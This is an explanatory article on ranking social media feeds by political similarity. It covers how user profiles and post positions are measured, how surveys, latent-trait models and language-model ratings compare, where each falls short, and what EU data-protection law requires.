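# Matching posts to users by political views: how the similarity scores are built and what they miss

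## What it means to match posts to a user's politics

Ranking by political similarity orders a social media feed by how close each post's politics are to the reader's. A user who wants lower taxes sees arguments for tax cuts near the top and calls for higher taxes further down. To build such a feed, someone has to find out what the user believes, work out what each post argues, place both on one numerical scale, and turn the distance between them into a score.

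Matching is mostly discussed out of worry that a feed full of congenial content, meaning content whose politics match the user's, might place people in an echo chamber, where they see mostly congenial content passed on by like-minded people. But researchers can also use the similarity scores to measure how one-sided a feed is, and designers can use them to find posts that a user will probably disagree with. How useful the results are depends on whether the scores describe the user and the posts correctly.

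### How a feed puts posts in order

Feeds exist because there are far more posts than anyone has time to read. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe a feed as a limited set of slots that a recommender system (the software that selects what a user sees) fills with posts. Moving one post up therefore moves others down.

To fill a feed, a site collects candidate posts, scores each one, and sorts them by score. Meta, which owns Facebook, says its system first gathers everything new from the user's friends, Pages and Groups and removes posts that break the site's rules. It then collects thousands of signals about each post, such as who shared it and how the user has responded to similar posts. More than 100 prediction models use these signals to estimate, for example, how likely the user is to comment. The system combines the predictions into a "relevance score" and sorts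 the posts by it. After that, it adds advertisements and recommended posts from accounts the user has no connection to.

X, formerly Twitter, works in much the same way, and because the company has published a good part of its code, outsiders can look at the arithmetic. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its inputs. The pool holds about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post a model predicts 15 probabilities, one for each kind of engagement (a like, a reply, a repost and so on). The base score is a weighted sum:

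S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is the weight X gives to that kind. X then multiplies the score by further factors. The published defaults are 0.75 for a post from someone the user doesn't follow and another 0.75 for a reply.

The 2025 code omits the real weights, but X has published weights at other times. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), the 2023 release gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. Post B has a 30% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a repost and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.0135 = 0.1835 and ranks below A.

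In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, A's score falls to 0.12 and B's to 0.175, so B now ranks above A, although nobody's predicted behaviour has changed. Someone at the company decided how much a reply counts, and adding political similarity to a feed would involve the same kind of decision.

The order of posts matters because people act more on what they see first. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that users liked and reposted posts nearer the top at a much higher rate. Some of that difference may exist because the feed puts better posts first.

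### What the score stands for

A feed can keep its pool and its sort and still become a very different feed if the score changes.

Under engagement ranking, the score predicts what the user will do, and the sum above doesn't include whether the user agrees with the post. The ranking can still match the user's politics. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), which covers systems that use a language model to reorder videos to fit a person's viewing history, notes that people's word choice correlates with their partisanship. A system that matches the language of the history will therefore also match its partisan lean, without being instructed to. Engagement ranking can also favor posts the user disagrees with, because people reply to posts that infuriate them and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. This fits the finding of Epstein,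 Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, that X's algorithmic feed amplifies posts at odds with users' stated values.

Ranking by political similarity scores each post by how close its views are to the user's. The score does not predict what the user will do, so the top-ranked post can be one the user fully agrees with but finds too dull to click on.

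A bridging score, a term from Ovadya and Thorburn, measures approval across a divide. In their simplest illustration, the post that both parties like ranks first and the most divisive post ranks last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this in real feeds during a six-month experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For one group of users, a language model rated each post from 1 to 5 on how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, then did the same for an average Democrat. The post's score was the lower of the two ratings, and it needed at least a 3 to qualify, so a post rated 3 for both parties qualified but one rated 5 for one party and 1 for the other did not. Everyone in this group drew on the same pool of qualifying posts, because the method doesn't require knowing any particular user's views.

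Suppose a furious post demands tax cuts and the user wants taxes to rise. Engagement ranking may lift the post if the user likes to argue. Similarity ranking pushes it down because it conflicts with the user's views, and a bridging score pushes it down because half the country strongly dislikes it. A helpful post on how to fill in a tax return may do well with both parties, but it takes no political position to compare with the user's, so a similarity method needs a rule for such posts.

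### The parts of the method

The experiment by Stray and colleagues also used political similarity to surprise users rather than to match their views. For 1,391 users, a ranker called *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that the team expected to surprise people. Some of these posts went against general political stereotypes and were the same for everyone. The team chose the others by comparing each user's views with the posts and their sources, which required nearly every part of a similarity feed.

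The method starts from a *profile*, a record of the user's political views stored as either one number or one number per issue. Participants answered a survey when they joined, and their profiles covered nine subjects: Donald Trump, the mainstream media, immigration, abortion, Israel, climate change, racism, the military and the economy. Gun control isn't on the list, so the method would have no answer from the user to compare with a post about guns. A profile's *issue coverage* is the share of the issues raised in posts on which the user's view is known.

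Each post then needs a *position*, which is where a user, post or source stands on a political scale. A content-based measure takes the position from what the post says, while an audience-based measure estimates it from who shares, clicks or follows. Stray and colleagues used a content-based measure, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated every post on the same nine subjects and on a general scale from liberal to conservative.

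A *source* is whoever publishes or shares a post, such as a news outlet, a page or a personal account. It can have a position too, and one way to calculate it is by averaging. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, a 2026 study, gives every news site a number from −1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right) based on its rating by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets. It then places each account at the mean of the sites it links to. Stray and colleagues instead compared each of a source's posts with the user, then averaged those comparisons. Whether the averaging comes before or after the comparison can change the result a great deal for a source that publishes opposite opinions.

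User and post scores can be compared only if they share a *common scale*. The survey in the experiment used a seven-point scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), but the instructions to GPT-4o reversed it. Comparing the raw numbers would have matched the most liberal users with the most conservative posts. Flipping one scale fixes this, but a user's 3 and a post's 3 may still not represent the same politics. Some researchers avoid the conversion by *joint scaling*, which estimates the positions of users and content together on one scale.

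Once a user's profile and a post or source are on the same scale, a formula can produce a *similarity score*, a number for how close they are. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of the field by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives a general form in which the user is a point b and the post is a point v in the same space. The space has one dimension if politics is a single left–right line, and more if each issue gets its own. The simplest score is the negative of the distance between the points, −‖b − v‖, so a perfect match scores 0 and everything else scores less. Stray and colleagues used a score that ran from 0 to 1.

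The last score is the *ranking score*, which sets the order of posts in a feed. It has to combine post similarity with source similarity, and perhaps also with predicted engagement. A feed built for agreement would favour posts where both similarities are high. The personalised part of *Challenging Stereotypes* instead looked for posts with high source similarity and middling post similarity, where the user agrees with the outlet but not the article, or for the reverse.

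A similarity ranking can reorder posts that the platform has already selected. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a related method for personal values, in which a survey sets the weights. The researchers took posts from each user's "For You" timeline on X, which the platform had picked for engagement, reordered them by the user's values and showed the top twenty. Stray and colleagues also started from the platform's selection. Their browser extension intercepted the first 30 to 50 posts before they appeared on screen and sent them to a server, which had half a second to return a new feed.

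### What a language model does when it rates a post

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing until, given the start of a passage, it assigns sensible probabilities to the words or fragments of words that could come next. To get a rating, a researcher writes a passage, called a prompt, that contains the post, a description of the scale and a request for a number. The model continues the passage, and the number it produces is the rating.

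The model scores posts without a fixed standard of left and right. The score comes from associations between wordings and political camps in the writing the model learned from, its developers' later adjustments, and the researcher's prompt. The same post can get a different score if the researcher describes the scale differently, or if the program runs again and picks among likely continuations at random.

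Stray and colleagues had GPT-4o explain each post, with a warning about sarcasm, then describe its tone and analyse its ideology before giving any ratings. The model generates text in order and uses its earlier output as input, so the ratings can build on the explanation. The prompt also said that the goal was to identify the kinds of people "most aligned" with the post, so the rating is a judgement about who would agree with it, and only indirectly about what its writer meant. Every scale allowed the answer "not applicable", so the model didn't have to invent a position on Israel for a post about abortion.

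*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested a simpler procedure, in which the researchers directly asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to place each political post on the left–right line. The model told the two sides apart 98% of the time on a collection of paired left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and 84.5% of the time on statements derived from Pew Research Center data about the values of Harris and Trump supporters. These results are good enough to take the approach seriously, but telling which side a plain statement belongs to is easier than judging how far left or right a post is. Real posts also contain jokes, screenshots and half-finished arguments, which can make them harder to place.

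Researchers are no longer the only ones who can rate posts by their politics. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code can use the company's language model, Grok, to label each post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label "does not affect the recommendations", and in the released code they found no filter, multiplier or model input that uses it. The system can also count how many posts of each kind a viewer received, but this is off by default. X hasn't published the prompt or a definition of "left", so outsiders can't repeat its labelling as they can repeat the experiment's with GPT-4o and the same prompt.

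### Four users and two outlets

A small invented example gives the method something definite to work on. There are four issues, and every position runs from −2 (left) to +2 (right). On taxes, +2 means large cuts and −2 means large increases. On immigration, +2 means far less of it and −2 far more. On climate, +2 means scrapping environmental rules and −2 tightening them sharply. On guns, +2 means removing restrictions on ownership and −2 adding strict ones. Four people have answered a survey on all four:

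| User | Taxes | Immigration | Climate | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cara | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Ana wants large tax cuts and far more immigration, and she would tighten environmental rules a little and loosen gun laws a little. Her views don't fit neatly with either party. Ben is in the middle on every issue. His zeros mean he would leave things roughly as they are; a skipped question would be blank. Dan and Cara are on the right on every issue, Dan mildly and Cara as far as the scale goes.

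Two outlets publish posts that could appear in their feeds. The Gazette has ten posts, all about taxes. Five argue for large cuts and sit at +2, and five argue for large increases and sit at −2. The Wire also has ten posts about taxes, all at 0. As with Ben's answers, each 0 marks a middle position on a question the post does address. Neither outlet has published anything on immigration, climate or guns.

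## The user's profile: from survey answers to a political position

The positions of Ana, Ben, Dan and Cara were given. Real users have to supply their own, and the quickest way to collect them is to ask each user for a single number.

### Asking people to place themselves

*Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) uses a common version of the left-right question. The survey mentions that people talk of "the left" and "the right", then asks, "How would you place your views on this scale, generally speaking?" Respondents pick a number from 0 to 10.

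People can place themselves on a political scale with some precision. In *A political spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) asked 508 Americans to mark their position on a slider from −50 (most liberal) to +50 (most conservative) at the start and end of a survey. The two answers differed by 5.25 points on average, which is small on a 100-point scale. But because both came from one sitting, they don't show whether people would give the same answer a year later.

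The number is a looser guide to what someone wants the government to do. The same respondents also rated their agreement with ten policy positions, and self-placement accounted for about 61% of the variation in their average policy score. The line that best fits the data is:

policy score = 0.52 × self-placement − 8

Someone who puts herself at +40, well past the slider's "very conservative" label at 32, has a predicted policy score of about +13. Someone at −40 has a predicted score of about −29. So a feed that relied on self-placement would tend to show conservatives posts to the right of the policies they support and, to a lesser degree, show liberals posts to the left of theirs. Part of the gap comes from the averaging, which puts anyone with mixed views nearer the middle.

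Some people also can't place themselves on a political scale. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) reports that 17.1% of respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, said they hadn't thought much about where they stood, while another 22.9% called themselves moderate. The Sabin-Miller survey combined these groups by labeling zero on its slider "Unsure/Centrist", so a 0 could come from someone like Ben, who has considered the issues and settled on centrist views, or from someone who doesn't know where they stand.

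### Averaging several answers

The usual alternative is to ask about particular issues and average the answers, since any single answer is partly noise. Ansolabehere, in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, attributes this noise to vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* found that, on average, 76% of the variation in answers to issue questions reflected real differences between people and 23% was random error. Five-point scales generally did better than eleven-point ones, which is mildly reassuring for a scale from −2 to +2.

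Random error shrinks when the survey asks more questions. Suppose each answer equals the person's true position plus an error, and the errors are independent and as likely to go up as down. If the typical error in one answer is σ, the typical error in the average of k answers is σ/√k. If that error is one point per question, averaging four questions reduces it to half a point, and averaging sixteen reduces it to a quarter. In the 76-to-23 split, four equally good questions about the same opinion would cut the random part from 23 to about 6, so real differences would make up roughly 93% of the new total.

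Asking more questions doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, so they will look right-wing if "agree" is always the right-wing answer. Survey writers guard against this by reversing the direction of some statements. The same study found that this kind of error was small.

The calculation also assumes that the questions measure the same opinion. Four questions about taxes measure someone's view on taxes better than one would. If the questions instead cover taxes, immigration, climate and guns, with one on each, it is much less clear what the average measures.

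### The latent-trait model

Political scientists often prefer a more elaborate method, a *latent-trait* model, which treats a person's left–right position as a hidden quantity that makes some answers more likely than others. The position they estimate from the whole pattern of answers is called the person's *ideal point*. The method comes from educational testing, where the hidden quantity is a pupil's ability and the answers are right or wrong.

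For a yes-or-no question, the version that Fowler and colleagues use is:

P(yes) = Λ(β(x − α)), where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the person's position, and Λ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The question's *difficulty*, α, also called the cutpoint, is the position at which a person is equally likely to say yes or no. A question about making abortions illegal has a cutpoint far to the right, because even most conservatives in the surveys that Fowler and colleagues analysed said no. The question's *discrimination*, β, is how sharply the answers separate people on either side of the cutpoint.

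Suppose a question about tax cuts has α = 0.5 and β = 2. Someone at x = 1.5 says yes with probability Λ(2), or 88%, while someone at x = −0.5 says yes with probability 12%. If β were 0.3, those figures would be 57% and 43%, and the answer would be very weak evidence of the person's position. When "yes" is the left-wing answer, β is negative.

A computer estimates x, α and β by searching for the values that make the answers people gave as probable as possible. A plain average counts every question equally, but this method has the advantage of giving little influence to questions that barely separate left from right. It also needs more data. Fowler and colleagues needed at least 20 questions per person for reliable estimates. Because the formula has no natural zero, researchers choose one, typically the average respondent. A latent score of 0 then means "average for this survey", which may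 be quite different from what Ben means by 0.

### How Ana and Ben become the same person

Ana's average is (2 − 2 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, and so is Ben's. A feed that stored only the average would send them both moderate posts about taxes and immigration. Ben would be happy with these posts. Ana wants large tax cuts and far more immigration, so she would disagree with nearly all of them.

The latent-trait model also places Ana in the middle if the four issues are treated as yes-or-no questions, each with its cutpoint in the middle and the same discrimination. She gives the right-wing answer on taxes and guns and the left-wing answer on immigration and climate, and this pattern is most probable at x = 0.

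| User | Average position | Right-wing answers out of four | Spread across issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Ben | 0 | 2, if he splits them evenly | 0 |
| Dan | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cara | +2 | 4 | 0 |

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a person's answers lie from their own average. The table also shows that the latent score can miss a difference that the plain average captures. Dan's views are mild and Cara's are extreme, but they give the same yes-or-no answers, so they get the same latent score, near the right-hand end. Only questions with cutpoints further out would separate them.

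In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) criticizes scores that reduce a person's views to a single political position. A voter with an extreme liberal view on one issue and an extreme conservative view on another scores in the middle, while a legislator with mildly conservative views on both issues gets the most conservative score possible. Broockman argues that the score measures how consistently someone sides with one camp, and that researchers mistake it for a measure of how moderate that person's views are.

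To see whether this happens with real people, Broockman asked Americans about twelve issues on seven-point scales. Each point described a concrete policy, and the two points at each end lay beyond what most politicians in either party support. Respondents also answered ordinary yes-or-no questions, from which Broockman estimated latent scores. People with scores in the middle chose about as many of the extreme policies as everyone else, so the scores did not measure moderation.

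A later draft of *A Political Spectrograph* (2026) supports the same conclusion with different evidence. The researchers asked people to place themselves on a slider, both overall and on thirteen separate issues, and measured how much each person's issue answers varied. The answers varied most among people who placed themselves near the middle overall. The slider's limits could cause some of this, because a person at the far right has no room to vary further right, but simulations of this effect never produced a pattern as strong as the real one. Many self-described moderates therefore look more like Ana than like Ben.

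Storing the spread along with the average would distinguish Ana from Ben, but not from her exact opposite, someone at −2 on taxes, +2 on immigration, +1 on climate and −1 on guns, who has the same average and spread. To tell those two apart, the profile has to store a separate score for each issue.

### Does one number describe most people?

How much this matters depends on how many people are like Ana, which political scientists have debated since 1964. That year, Philip Converse examined "constraint" among Americans, the degree to which a person's view on one issue predicts their view on another. He found so little of it along the left–right line that he called the public "remarkably innocent" of the belief systems familiar to politically sophisticated people.

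However, noisy questions would produce weak correlations even if people had perfectly orderly views. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged answers to many questions within a broad area, such as economic policy or moral issues. The averages were far more stable over time than single answers and predicted votes much better. People did have real views, but single questions had measured them badly.

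Broockman tested whether noise could also explain the weak links *between* issues. If every answer is a noisy reading of one underlying position, answers to the same question asked twice should correlate about as weakly as answers to two different questions. Broockman asked 515 people the same questions twice, weeks apart. Answers to the same question correlated at 0.56 on average, and answers to different questions at only 0.13. People tended to keep their views on a particular issue, but their views on other issues did little to predict them.

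This is consistent with what Ansolabehere and colleagues showed about averaging within an area, but it is a strong reason not to average the areas together.

Fowler and colleagues defended the single left–right line, at least for most people. They pointed out that a genuine centrist also gives a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, but a predictable one. For example, the centrist opposes both raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as a conservative answer, and lowering it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. Someone like Ana would give a mixture that can't be predicted from her position on the line.

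One statistical model sorts survey respondents into three types by their pattern of answers. The first type follows the latent-trait formula, which predicts answers from a person's position on a line. The second answers as if tossing a coin. The third has real opinions that don't follow the line, and the model gives all its members the same probability of saying yes to any given question. In surveys of more than 285,000 Americans, the model put an estimated 72.8% of respondents in the first type, 6.5% in the second and 20.7% in the third. One survey allowed a check on the model because it asked about both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15. People whom the model had labelled as moderates on the line were much more likely than others to reject both, as true centrists should.

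Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argued that the high figure comes from how the model defines its types. People who follow the line can sit anywhere along it, but those who don't must all share a single set of tendencies. More people will lie close to a line than to a single point, whatever their politics. Ana and her exact opposite, for example, cannot both belong to the second group, so at least one of them will probably be classed as a moderate on the line.

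A test of the model used artificial respondents, including 5,000 whose views in fifteen policy areas were unrelated. The model put 75% of these people on the left–right line. It labelled 44% of them as moderates on the line, compared with 18% of the respondents whose views did follow it, even though the simulation gave both groups equally many moderate opinions.

A second test raised a more serious problem. Broockman and Lauderdale made artificial copies of the real surveys in which the same process generated every respondent's answers, so there were no separate types to find. The model still reported about the same share of people on the line. The 72.8% therefore can't be a count of people whom one number describes well. The test doesn't undermine the minimum-wage check, which is decent evidence that real centrists exist. On the typical issue in Broockman's survey, though, only 18% of people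 chose the policy between the two parties' positions.

For a feed, the most important estimates are of how much a single score can predict. Broockman and Lauderdale estimate that a single dimension explains about 30% of the variation in the opinions people express, and that left–right ideology explains about 25% of the part that is stable over time. Fowler and colleagues partly agree, noting that a person's past answer to a question predicts their next answer better than their average ideology does. To choose an immigration post for Ana, a feed needs data on her views on immigration, and her overall score is a poor substitute.

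Sabin-Miller and colleagues found that people place themselves on the left–right scale consistently and largely agree about where a given opinion falls on it. They suggest that most people use the scale like a foreign language, to communicate views they formed in some other way. If that is right, self-placement is useful for guessing which side someone is on but a bad basis for inferring their view on a particular issue.

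### Telling odd opinions from bad answers

A profile with one number per issue gives up much of the protection that averaging provides. Suppose Ana's −2 on immigration rests on a single question. It might be her real view, or she might have misread the scale. Broockman and Lauderdale describe how repeated surveys can separate the two, by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = β(x − α) + ν + ε

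The first part is the answer that the person's overall position predicts. ν is a departure from that prediction that stays the same each time the person answers, and ε is a departure that changes. For Ana, the left–right line predicts roughly 0 on immigration. If she answers −2 today and −2 again in three months, the difference from 0 goes into ν, and the profile should keep it. If her second answer is +1, most of that difference is probably ε. In a single survey, ν and ε look identical, and a one-dimensional model counts both as error.

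The simple remedy is to ask two or three questions on each issue and average the answers only within that issue. With nine issues, the number Stray and colleagues used, that means 18 to 27 questions. Most people would answer that many in a paid study, but a platform that asked new users to do so would lose many of them. The survey would still miss users' views on any issue it left out.

### Watching what people do

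Platforms already record what each user clicks, likes and writes, and they can estimate a political position from that record without asking the user anything. The estimate depends a lot on which of those actions they use.

Barrie and colleagues built a working copy of a social media site and gave participants two minutes with a feed of politicians' posts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. The site cut off each post after about 100 characters, and participants had to click "Read more" to see the rest. They ran the study once in Britain and three times in the United States. Across the four studies combined, a participant one standard deviation further to the right had about 8% higher odds of opening a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one, and nearly double the odds of liking or sharing one. The odds of liking or sharing more than tripled in the American sample that most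 closely matched the national population.

A profile built from likes would make the same person look more partisan than one built from reading. Neither is a direct record of belief, since people open posts out of curiosity and share some to mock them. The gap between the two profiles may be smaller on a real platform, where names and pictures make a post's politics more obvious and people might skip the other side's posts sooner.

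What people click on can also differ from what they would choose on reflection. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, rates as unreliable. When participants put together a feed for an imaginary user, it was of higher quality than a feed built for engagement, and they found it more satisfying. The researchers had screened out people who showed no such gap, so the study doesn't show how common it is. It also concerns the quality of sources rather than their politics, and people may well click on low-quality posts from their own side. Still, it is a reason to doubt that clicks alone show what a user wants from a feed.

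People's posts can reveal their politics even when the posts are about something else. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on Debate.org and Reddit. The paper scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses for a party that were right with the share of its members the model found. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect score is 1. Using only discussions outside politics, the model scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. On Debate.org, posts about religion were almost as revealing as posts about politics (0.742 against 0.750), while posts about sports, music and fashion were much less so.

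Much of that accuracy came from combining posts, for the same reason that several survey questions work better than one. On Reddit, the score for a single batch of comments was only 0.606. The model rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and taking a majority vote among its most confident guesses about each person raised the score to 0.799.

The Reddit users were easy to classify, though. Lee and colleagues picked people whose comments regularly won approval in a conservative or a Democratic forum, so they were probably more partisan than most. The model also only had to choose between two parties. Choosing one for Ana would assign her all of that party's opinions, including several she rejects. A survey covers issues the user never mentions online, but it goes out of date. A profile based on behaviour updates automatically, but only from the user's reactions to posts the feed has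 shown them.

### What EU law says about political profiles

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as especially sensitive. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing" them unless one of a list of exceptions applies. The most obvious exception for a feed is the user's explicit consent for a stated purpose, which a survey can ask for on its first page. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but it is hard to argue that someone who posts about religion has published their party preference. A platform that infers politics from ordinary conversation would therefore have a much weaker legal case than one that surveys users with their consent. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each of their recommender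 systems that doesn't rely on profiling. Such a platform could offer a feed ranked by political similarity to users who agree to it, but it would also have to offer one that ignores the profile, such as a chronological feed.

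## The post's position: rating the politics of a single post

A feed can match posts to a user's political profile only if each post has a political position. That position is hard to determine, partly because "the politics of a post" can mean at least five different things.

### What the rating describes

A post's *topic* is the issue it raises, such as taxes. Its *stance* is its position on what should be done about that issue, which the scale from −2 to +2 records. Its *slant* is its overall lean to the left or right, which can show in the choice of facts and words even when the post doesn't argue for anything. Its *tone* is the attitude it expresses toward people who disagree. The *author's politics* are the person's own views, which may not show in the post.

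Suppose a senator calls for large tax cuts and thanks opponents for a fair debate, while another user writes that only a traitor would vote against the same cuts. Both posts are about taxes and both are rated +2, but the first is civil and the second is hostile. If the senator is a Democrat, the first post also takes a right-leaning stance despite having a left-leaning author.

*Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured issue, political leaning and toxicity separately in 726,566 X posts from the weeks around the 2024 US election. One language model assigned each post to one of ten campaign issues, and another labelled it left, right or neutral from its text alone. A third program flagged toxic language in 15.2% of the posts.

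Tone needs its own score because a feed that ranked by stance alone would treat the senator's post and the "traitor" post the same, and tone has its own effects on readers. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found in a week-long experiment on X that people who saw more hostility towards political opponents came to feel colder towards the other party.

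Rating a post by its author's politics causes a different problem. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, gave seven language models 200 posts from a political forum and asked whether each was left or right. The models were correct 34% to 42.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. When they also received a summary of the author's other posts, accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 74%. But an answer counted as correct only if it matched the author's declared affiliation, so a Democrat's post in favour of tax cuts would count as left. The summaries helped the models guess the author's affiliation, which isn't the same as judging the post better. A feed that rated posts this way could hide that Democrat's argument from Ana, who agrees with it.

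### Rating by trained people

Researchers who rate posts by hand start with a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for doubtful cases. Several people label the same posts independently and compare the results. Cao and colleagues had three annotators label 100 posts, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions. The majority labels became the standard for the model that labelled the remaining posts.

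The simplest measure of agreement is the share of posts on which two raters chose the same label, but it flatters them when one label is very common. Suppose each of two raters calls 90 posts out of 100 neutral and 10 right-wing. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 posts, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

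Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agree on 88 posts, κ = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which is much less impressive than the raw agreement of 88%.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

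On a numerical scale, alpha can also count a −2 against a +2 as a worse disagreement than a +1 against a +2.

People tend to agree only moderately when they judge political material. Lee and colleagues had five people read 50 comments by each user and guess the user's party. The majority guess was right for 92% of users, but the average kappa between pairs of readers was 0.576. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether politicians' posts were controversial and got a kappa of 0.63.

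If people disagree this much, a model that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 14 political science studies. For each study, 13 language models, three PhD students and a pool of 165 crowd workers used the same codebook to sort 100 texts into two categories. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and crowd workers did noticeably worse. The texts that divided the students also divided the models, and clearer instructions raised agreement in both groups. The three students wrote the paper, though, and people with similar training may miss the same things.

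Accuracy figures can also hide disagreement among the human raters. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, reran an older study in which two trained assistants had judged whether tweets were about content moderation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched their labels on 91.1% of tweets from 2021 and 84.2% of those from 2023. But these scores cover only the tweets on which the two assistants agreed (93.9% and 85.6% of those they had both coded), so the test left out the tweets that people found hardest.

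### Rating by a prompted language model

A designer can change a prompt's instructions, any worked examples, the scale, and whether the model can answer that the post isn't political. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) varied some of these in *Whose Side Are You On?*, a different paper with the same main title as Osman and colleagues'. They asked GPT-4o to label news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative. Given only the titles, it matched the reference label for 64% of the videos. For articles, the reference labels came from two companies that rate news, and it matched 69% of Ad Fontes' labels and 50% of AllSides'. Guessing would get about a third right.

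Adding twelve labelled examples raised the figure for videos from 64% to 69%, while asking the model to think step by step lowered it to 62%. Naming the source produced the biggest gain. With both the examples and the source, GPT-4o matched 74% of the video labels and 87% of the labels in each set of articles.

That 87% is less useful to a feed than it looks, because AllSides' article labels closely follow the outlet. A model can often get the label right from the outlet's reputation alone. If the feed also scores the source separately, it will count the outlet twice. GPT-4o's 79% agreement with an expert who labelled 561 of the videos may be more relevant. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may do better.

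The choice of scale also affects the results. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compared model scores for political leaning with human labels across several models, prompts and scales. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for left, centre and right, ranged from 0.34 to 0.65. Adding a scoring rubric lowered the result for every model and scale, so longer instructions don't always help. However, the human labels described the outlet that published each sentence rather than the sentence itself. A left-leaning outlet publishes plenty of neutral sentences, so some of the scores counted as errors were probably correct.

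Few studies check whether models can judge how far left or right a text is, which a scale from −2 to +2 requires. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had three volunteers rate 100 texts from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The average score from three model judges correlated with the volunteers' average at r = 0.626, so each accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. The texts were language models' answers, and real posts are probably less tidy.

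Most posts in a feed aren't political, so designers often filter out the non-political ones before rating the rest. Osman and colleagues used a small model to pick out controversial posts. Of the posts it flagged, 86% were also controversial according to the annotators' agreed label, but it missed 35% of the posts they considered controversial. In a feed, the missed posts would count as non-political and be left out of the similarity calculation.

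Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Denney and DiGiuseppe paid one or two cents per thousand short answers from GPT-6 Luna at its cheapest rate, so rating 50 posts on nine issues would cost less than a cent. Each answer took about a second, but Stray and colleagues' server had to return a whole feed within half a second, so a feed's server would have to rate posts before the user arrives.

### The labels in the Bluesky election experiment

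An experiment on Bluesky, published in *Nature* in 2026, shows how a prompted model can measure feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), the researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The supplement to the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, describes the labelling.

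GPT-4o mini first classified posts as "sociopolitical" or not, a category that covered government and elections as well as issues such as education and the environment. It then labelled each sociopolitical post left-leaning, moderate, right-leaning or unclear. The team compared these labels with each participant's own side, taken from a questionnaire filled in beforehand, to calculate what share of the person's feed came from their own side. None of the three feeds ranked posts by these labels. The redesigned feed pushed down political posts that a separate Google tool rated as toxic and raised those it rated as constructive.

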